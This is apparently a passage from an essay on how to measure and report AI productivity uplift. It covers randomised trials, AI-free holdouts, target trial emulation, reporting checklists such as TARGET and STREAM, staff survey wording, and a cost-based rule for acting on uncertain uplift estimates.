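*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers register one main outcome and an analysis plan before collecting data. For new causal claims, it also recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, which would cut the 23% to about 2.5%. The lower rate requires either a larger trial or accepting a greater chance of missing a real effect.

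A trial's plan needs to register a threshold and state whether the estimate itself or one end of its interval has to cross it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trials with biology experts found an uplift of 1.82x for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97x for Claude Opus 4.5, against a registered threshold of 2x. Registration prevented anyone from moving the threshold after seeing the 1.97x result, but in most trials a gap of 0.03 could be due to chance.

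### Keeping some work free of AI

The random draw is the most useful item in the invented claim, but also the hardest to sustain. METR found that people increasingly refuse to work without AI. Permanently keeping a small share of the work free of AI is easier to defend than running a large trial. If the company repairs 2,000 bugs a year and keeps 5% of them free of AI, 100 repairs a year will be slower. The interval around 1.67x would then run from about 1.4x to 2.0x, assuming repair times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale. Halving the interval's width would take roughly four times as many repairs without AI.

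Companies that introduce a tool in stages can also get a comparison group with little extra effort. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies. One pointed out that companies often can't give a new tool to everybody at once anyway. The order in which teams get the tool has to depend on a lottery or a technical limit, not on how keen each team is. Some interviewees also suggested an amnesty at the end of a study, so that people in the group without AI can admit to having used it.

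Records from before AI are worth saving even if nobody plans to use them yet, because they can't be recreated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track staff numbers, the uses of their computing power and how researchers divide their time, which Kwa had to guess. The exact version of the AI matters too. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing more requests while the team was designing its experiment, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version.

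### Bounds for what nobody measured

Suppose the company's engineers keep 20% of bugs out of the draw because they won't repair them by hand. The averages of 3 days with AI and 5 days without it then cover only the other 80%. The withheld bugs take 2 days with AI. Without it, they would take at least 2 days if AI doesn't slow the engineers down, and at most 15 if no similar bug took longer before AI. The average over all bugs is then 2.8 days with AI and between 4.4 and 7 days without it, so the speedup is between about 1.6x and 2.5x, before allowing for chance.

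This range is wide, but each end follows from an assumption that a reader can dispute. We can also bound the uplift in value when the mix of work changes. METR (2026) showed that it lies between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks if people choose their work sensibly.

Researchers who find no clear effect in a trial should also report an upper bound on the effect. Hong and colleagues wrote that their pooled estimate made an average uplift above 2.6x per task unlikely. That bound is far more useful to a policymaker than "no significant effect", which many readers would take to mean that the AI didn't help.

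### Describing the trial that nobody ran

A company without a random draw can describe the trial it would have liked to run and check how closely its records match that trial. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, give the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Manufacturers were unlikely to run large trials comparing their vaccines with each other's, so researchers compared them using routine health records.

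The method prevents the easy mistake of crediting AI for a project's survival before it used AI. Say a laboratory starts 100 projects and cancels 40 of them in the first three months. In month four, 30 of the 60 surviving projects start to use AI. It makes no difference, and half the survivors succeed whether or not they use it. The success rate is 50% for the AI projects (15 of 30) but only 21% for the rest (15 of 70), which include the 40 cancelled projects. AI seems to more than double the success rate because only projects that survived the first three months could join the AI group.

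In a real trial, follow-up would start for both groups on the day of the draw. Starting it in month four for all 60 survivors gives 50% in each group. Design mistakes are common even in medicine. Hansford and colleagues cite a review of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, in which 70% of the studies had at least one design mistake.

*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues) provides a 21-item checklist called TARGET. Researchers state who could have joined the imagined trial, which options it would compare, when follow-up would start and end, and what it would measure and assume. They also explain how they reproduced each part with the real data. Studies of AI could use the checklist almost unchanged.

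TARGET can't remove hidden differences between people who adopt AI and people who don't. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* also warns against using TARGET to score a study's quality, since researchers can report every item on its checklist and still be wrong.

### Reporting standards for AI studies

*Principles and Guidelines* offers a one-sentence template for claims based on randomised trials. The company's version might read: "For bugs that customers reported in one product in 2026, letting engineers use AI cut the average repair time from 5 days to 3 (a speedup of 1.67x, 95% interval 1.4x to 2.0x), compared with working without it; other products need their own evidence." A claim that doesn't fit the template usually goes beyond what its study supports. Nobody has yet tested whether following the full set of 33 guidelines improves research.

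The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed also want studies to name the technology that AI displaces. Before GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, programmers already had software that completed their lines of code, so a trial of Copilot measures its advantage over those older tools. One researcher complained that company reports often don't reveal whether participants had a day or a week for a task.

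*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of what AI models know about chemical and biological weapons. Under this standard, a report that compares a model with people should explain who they were, how the developer recruited them, how well they did and how their test differed from the model's. A report without a human comparison should explain why and offer another reference point. The paper cites Wei and colleagues (2025) on reports that place a model "above human average" without defining those humans' expertise. "Faster than a human" is unclear in the same way, since a specialist may take an hour to do what takes a beginner a week.

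Under STREAM, a report should also state what result would prove its conclusions wrong, whether the developer wrote that down beforehand, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Developers can give sensitive details to an independent body and publish its statement instead, which would partly solve the problem of redacted evidence.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from the spring of 2025 with STREAM. All three included some of the recommended details, though inconsistently, and all three omitted a few others. STREAM came out after those reports, so the developers weren't ignoring it, but they could have improved their reports just by copying one another's best reporting practices.

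### Questions for a staff survey

In a Redwood Research post on Anthropic's 4x figure, Greenblatt asks the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it, and to state whether it believes the result. If the poll was a low-effort exercise, Greenblatt wants Anthropic to admit that. Greenblatt would also like estimates from named leaders and, ideally, an outside group to run the surveys.

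A survey's wording matters, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows. In February 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" couldn't show that the chance was very low.

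Anthropic contacted the five people who first gave a higher answer to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but following up only on the higher answers can only lower the result. One heading in the survey also referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommends neutral wording, an option for a chance below 1%, a larger sample and a description of how much access each person had to the model. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the survey, such as its own tests and months of public use.

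Similarly, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* can't measure the size of a slowdown like the one in METR's first trial. It offers bands such as 0–20% and 20–40% for getting more done with Claude, but only one option for getting less done, so someone whose output fell by 2% gives the same answer as someone whose output fell by 40%.

Asking respondents for a prediction makes a survey easier to check. The median respondent to METR's survey of technical workers expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, up from 2 times in March 2026. METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with their later answers. Those answers will still be opinions, so *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also lists measures such as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score.

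### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence, from weakest to strongest | The most it can support |
|---|---|
| One striking case | AI has done this at least once |
| A survey of users | Users believe AI speeds them up by about this much |
| A count before and after AI | The pace changed, for whatever reason |
| A break in a trend that survives placebo dates | The pace changed more than its history predicts, at about the right time |
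| A matched comparison group | AI users were faster than similar people without it, and AI is a likely cause |
| A randomised trial that measures output | Access to AI changed the output of these people on these tasks |
| A randomised trial that measures the final outcome | Access to AI changed the result that people care about, in this setting |

This ranking assumes honest and competent work. Even the withdrawn MIT paper would have ranked near the top. A trial's results also become outdated quickly as the tools improve. A very large effect can make up for a weaker design. For example, we don't need a randomised trial to see that open problems in mathematics are being solved faster than before.

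Even a good trial gives better evidence about whether AI sped up an activity than about how large the speedup was. *Principles and Guidelines* cites large checks of social and behavioural research in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original number. When other teams repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half as large. A single trial that finds a 60% gain is therefore decent evidence that there was some gain, but poor evidence that the gain was as large as 60%.

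*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects the aim of such rankings. It argues that statistical tests make little sense for uplift studies, because regulators don't yet need a single yes-or-no answer, and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. Description can explain why a speedup appears, which a ratio can't. But a company that has written "2x" into its rules needs a number, which watching people work won't provide.

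### Three headlines rewritten

| Headline claim | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Iran: "Record pace of strikes" | The United States and Israel together hit an estimated 1,000 targets a day in the first four days, about twice Israel's average over its first 23 days in Gaza. AI's contribution is unknown. |
| AI made intruders 65% faster | In CrowdStrike's cases, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second computer in 2025, when the earlier trend pointed to 31–38 minutes. CrowdStrike has not shown that AI caused the difference. |
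| AI "validated new drug in 46 days" | A team using AI took 46 days to design, make and test molecules against a well-known protein. The best one resembled an existing drug, and nobody timed chemists doing the same job without AI. |

Editors rarely have room for that much detail, but short headlines can still be accurate, as in "Two air forces hit twice Gaza's daily targets in Iran", "Intruders spread in 29 minutes, faster than trend" and "AI helps design promising molecule in 46 days".

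### Warnings that can't wait

Clean baselines take time, which analysts may not have when a risk is moving fast. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published their results in February 2026. METR began its review of Anthropic's risk report on 6 March and delivered it on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover. If analysts had to complete a careful trial before warning of a risk, their warnings would usually be about the previous year's models.

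A lack of evidence for a speedup doesn't show that there was none. A small trial can easily miss a doubling in speed. Governments haven't published the figures that would show whether AI sped up the strikes on Iran, so the lack of proof there is mostly due to their secrecy.

These are good reasons to act before the evidence is complete, but not to inflate the number. Many urgent decisions don't depend on the cause. If intruders spread through a network in 29 minutes, its defenders have to respond faster than that, whether the cause is AI, better-organised gangs or a different mix of attacks. A warning can give the current pace before anyone has worked out how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

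When a decision does depend on the speedup, a range is often enough. If the invented company's AI pays for itself at any speedup above 1.3x, the whole range from 1.6x to 2.5x supports keeping it, and a more precise figure wouldn't change the decision. If the critical level lies inside the range, the decision depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the true speedup is above the critical level, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the net loss from failing to act when it was necessary. Waiting has an expected cost of pL and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is better to act when

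p > C / (C + L)

If failing to act would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense for a company to act once p, the probability that the true uplift is above the threshold, exceeds 10%. The company should then treat an estimated uplift of 1.97x as having crossed a 2x threshold, because almost any realistic uncertainty leaves more than a 10% chance that the true uplift is above 2x. If a false alarm would be nine times as bad as failing to act, the company should wait until p exceeds 90%.

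People will disagree about p, and anyone who wants action can raise the top of a range, so each end needs a stated reason, as the 15 days had in the bug example. Small, reversible steps, such as closer monitoring or a short delay to a release, have a low C and make sense early, while large or permanent ones need a higher p. Whoever takes an early step should set a date for reviewing it and start collecting the data that would narrow the range by then.
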